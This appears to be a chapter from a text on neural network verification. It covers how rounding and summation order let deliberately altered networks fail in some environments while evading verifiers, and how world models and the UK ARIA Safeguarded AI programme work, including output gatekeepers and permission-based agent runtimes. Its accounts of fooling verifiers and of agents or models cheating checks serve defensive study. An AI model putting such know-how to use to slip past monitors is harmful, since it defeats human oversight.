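The proofs in earlier sections relate a mathematical function to a specification. The program that people run differs slightly from that function, because computers round numbers. The specification also tends to differ from what people want, because many kinds of harm have no formula. A faster verifier would not solve either problem.

### One sum with two answers

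Single-precision numbers, which take up 32 bits, have 24 significant binary digits. They can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that only the even ones. A computer that adds 1 to 2²⁴ has to round, and under the usual rule it gets 2²⁴ again. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

| Order | Exact result | Double precision (64 bits) | Single precision |
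|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every neuron computes a sum, often with thousands of terms, and a graphics card splits long sums among many processing units. The order in which the terms are added depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On some systems it changes from run to run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have without rounding, while a practically sound one bounds every output the running program can produce. Several well-known verifiers are claimed to be theoretically sound even though they compute with rounded numbers. Szász and colleagues prove that the methods behind these verifiers, including interval and linear bounds,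 do not guarantee practical soundness.

The table shows why. A verifier that adds in the first order finds no rounding error at any step and concludes that the sum is 2. That is correct for the mathematical network, but a single-precision program that adds in the second order returns 0.

Interval arithmetic bounds the program's output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the program. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier needs to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, can miss the smallest result. They suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard in general.

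### Networks that behave differently on different computers

To test real verification tools, Szász and colleagues made altered versions of a small classifier of handwritten digits. Each version has extra units that react to the precision or order of the arithmetic and cause wrong answers in some computing environments. One of these networks labels 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another.

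They ran the three order-sensitive versions in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, ordinary processors or graphics cards, and batches of one or ten images. With the library PyTorch on a graphics card, one version failed on single images but worked normally on batches of ten. They then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 images each:

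| What triggers the fault | Environments where the network failed | Configurations that missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | All with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easily triggered | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder to trigger | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, very hard to trigger | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The last network never failed in these environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, because working out every order a complex system might use is very hard.

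These networks were designed to fail, whereas in an ordinary network rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so a proof that the correct class leads by a comfortable margin would normally still hold. The results matter most to someone verifying a network from a supplier they don't trust, but also for inputs close to a decision boundary. Szász and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the operations was enough to create adversarial inputs.

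### What it costs to account for rounding

The usual fix is outward rounding, where the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the range from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0 to 2, which contains the exact answer, 1.

Few verifiers account rigorously for rounding errors, according to Tsao and Talbot in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. PyRAT, one of the stronger tools in the 2026 competition, rounds outward on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which does not let a program choose the rounding direction. Some other tools round outward on both CPUs and GPUs while they propagate bounds. To make their verification complete, however, they call general optimisation solvers, which may reintroduce rounding errors.

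Tsao and Talbot are developing JET, a solver that rounds outward on graphics cards, and have tried it on the competition's 3-SAT networks. JET uses intervals, which are usually looser than linear bounds, and it stops splitting a box once its width falls to one millionth. So using outward rounding currently means losing some of the speed or precision of the leading tools.

Outward rounding also protects only the claim about the exact network. Every step in the first row of the table of sums is exact, so outward rounding changes nothing there, and the verifier still misses the program that returns 0.

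A verifier can cover the program itself by using a bit-exact model, which reproduces the program's precision, rounding and order of operations. Szász and colleagues consider a deterministic environment a great advantage for this kind of verification, but the verifier has to follow every detail of that environment. The developer then has to keep the hardware, software library and batch size fixed, and the program may run slower because it can't use other orders of operations. An update that changes the order in which numbers are added invalidates the proof.

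Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, makes this easier because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the available range. But it has the drawbacks described earlier for quantised networks, which can lose accuracy and are hard to verify exactly.

A verifier could instead widen its bounds on each sum to cover every order of addition. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error of a sum of n numbers in single precision is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the total of their absolute values. For the sum in the table, that is about 6, so the result lies between −4 and 8 in any order, and the verifier can no longer rule out 0.

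This margin takes little computation and is small for ordinary sums, about 0.024 for 4,097 terms whose absolute values total 100. But the margins accumulate from layer to layer, as other errors in the bounds do. If the program also kept its running totals in the common 16-bit format, which has 11 significant binary digits, the same formula would give a margin of 200, too large to be useful.

Someone who receives a proof also needs evidence that it concerns the system they are using. For example, a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see which weights produced the answer. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, lists providing such evidence among the unsolved problems of passing proofs between organisations.

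### Harm has no formula in the network's outputs

Local robustness can be written as a formula using only the network's inputs and outputs. "Does not help cause harm" can't, because whether an output causes harm depends on what happens afterwards. For example, a description of how a lock works may help a locksmith or a burglar, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with a false caption.

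A proof can use a property of the text in place of harm, but text with that property may still be harmful. Suppose a developer proves that a model starts its reply to every prompt in some set with "I can't help with that". The proof would hold even if the model gave full instructions in the next sentence.

A formula for harm needs a function besides the network f. Let W(s, y) be the state of the world that results when the network produces output y in situation s. The safety property is that W(s, f(x)) is acceptable for every allowed input x and every situation s in which x can occur. Someone has to supply W and define "acceptable", because the network's weights don't specify either.

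### A world model, a specification and a verifier

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed doing this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

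If a neural network steers a warehouse cart, the specification might be that the cart never hits a stationary obstacle. In the world model, the cart moves at no more than 2 metres per second, starts to brake within half a second of being ordered to, and then slows by at least 2 metres per second every second. It therefore travels at most 1 metre before it starts to brake and at most 1 metre while braking. So it is enough to prove that the network orders the cart to brake whenever an obstacle ahead comes within 2 metres.

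Suppose the floor is wet and the cart slows by only 1 metre per second every second. Braking now takes 2 metres, so the cart needs 3 metres in total and hits the obstacle. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model was wrong about the floor.

A controller acts repeatedly, so the verifier also needs a way to cover an unlimited number of steps. Suppose the controller of a cold store halves the temperature error at each step, while outside disturbances add at most 1 degree. If the error is at most 2 degrees now, it is at most ½ × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so checking one step is enough to prove that the error never exceeds 2 degrees.

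The region "at most 2 degrees" is a certificate. Ammann expects nobody will be able to write such certificates by hand for complicated systems, and suggests training neural networks to find them. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Critics of the proposal object that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that no complete set of rules exists for biology or human behaviour. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. One analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, and the proof did not address the rest.

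The critics' main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that the machine never produces anything harmful, one would have to predict what an unknown virus does to a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex, and an infection may last weeks.

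Such a model would also need data about its starting state. By 2024, Google scientists and their colleagues had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Proponents reply that they want to prove narrower properties. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it can't make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, which requires comparing sequences rather than simulating a body. Other examples are a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. These properties are much easier to formalise than "does no harm", but they don't guarantee it. For example, a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass the check.

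A second reply is that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of being exact, just as a verifier encloses a ReLU between two lines. If the model of the cart allows for wet floors, a proof that the cart brakes at 3 metres covers both wet and dry floors, though the cart will stop earlier than necessary on dry ones. An older list of projects on the *Safeguarded AI* pages of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, includes this kind of over-approximation as a goal. ARIA funds the programme for which Ammann wrote the plan. Ammann also wants models to express both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

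The system can also check the model during operation. A monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions, and a simple backup controller takes over when they disagree. If the cart slows less than expected, for instance, the backup can limit its speed from then on. This works only if the monitor detects the problem in time and a safe fallback exists, such as stopping the cart. There is no such fallback for instructions a chatbot has already given, because nobody can take them back.

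Some proponents expect AI to help build the world models. Critics answer that AI has so far been more useful for finding proofs than for discovering the rules of biology or collecting data. If building good world models requires an AI far beyond human experts, the models will arrive too late to make that AI safe.

The disagreement is partly about how likely the world model is to be wrong in some way that matters. Let δ be that probability, and let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the model is right. The total probability of harm is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the limit is about 1%, and proving a smaller ε would barely lower it. Only experiments and experience can show that δ is small.

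Engineers can measure the brakes of a cart on a known floor and make δ small, but nobody knows how to estimate δ for the effect of arbitrary text on society. The critics' case is therefore strong against proofs that a general-purpose chatbot does no harm, but much weaker against proofs about machines that engineers already model well.

### Proving something about the software around the model

A developer can also leave the neural network unverified and verify a simpler program that controls what the network can do. On the cart, a few lines of code could apply the brakes whenever an obstacle comes within 3 metres, whatever the network outputs. The proof then depends only on the world model and those lines, so the network can be any size.

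ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, describes two such components for language models. One is a verified output path, in which every piece of text, tool call or command to a machine must pass through a fixed series of checks before it leaves the system. The proof shows that no output can bypass these checks. The call describes this guarantee as structural because it does not cover whether the checks judge correctly. If the checks miss 1% of harmful outputs, that 1% still leaves the system even though the proof holds.

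The other component is a runtime for AI agents, based on permissions that an agent can't forge. Each agent holds a separate permission for every file, tool or network address it may use. The proof shows that even if an attacker takes over an agent, the agent can't do anything for which it lacks permission. The attacker could still misuse the permissions the agent has, for example by making an agent that may read customer records and send emails email the records to a stranger.

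Developers can also verify the code that a model writes. The model produces a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. Developers don't have to trust the model, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary tests, because the proof must cover every case.

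A proof shows only that the network meets its specification, and the specification may leave out a necessary condition. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but one would be harder to spot in the specification for a payment system, which may have hundreds of conditions.

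Verifying software used to take a great deal of work. ARIA estimates that it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI is reducing this work. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust with the tool Verus, and 27% in Lean. These figures predate the models of 2026.

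There is good evidence that verified components can resist attack. In HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, professional attackers tried to break into vehicles that used such components, including a crewed helicopter, and failed to compromise the components.

ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that attackers may use a route its authors did not consider, and that unverified parts may fail. A compiler bug can turn correct source code into a faulty program, and the processor may leak information. An AI that searches for proofs may also find one that the proof checker wrongly accepts. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on the software itself. The rest comes from methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers, which these proofs do not address.

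### ARIA's programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million attempt to put many of these ideas into practice. According to Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, its first director, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's actions against a world model.

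In November 2025, the programme gave up part of that plan when it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in the ARIA interview that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

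ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the focus of its applications. According to the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and events had disproved this. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with software that attackers cannot break.

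The programme still includes some work on physical systems and neural networks. The first-round projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their planned end, and the tools are meant to handle systems that contain neural controllers.

ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under the call, teams work in eight-week cycles. Each team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and the original team reviews the results and chooses the next target in the last week. The call set 1 September 2026 as the starting date, so the first cycle should end in late October. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

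The call also gives six examples of suitable targets: the output path, the agent runtime, a proof checker, and three pieces of network security software. None requires a proof about what a language model itself will do.
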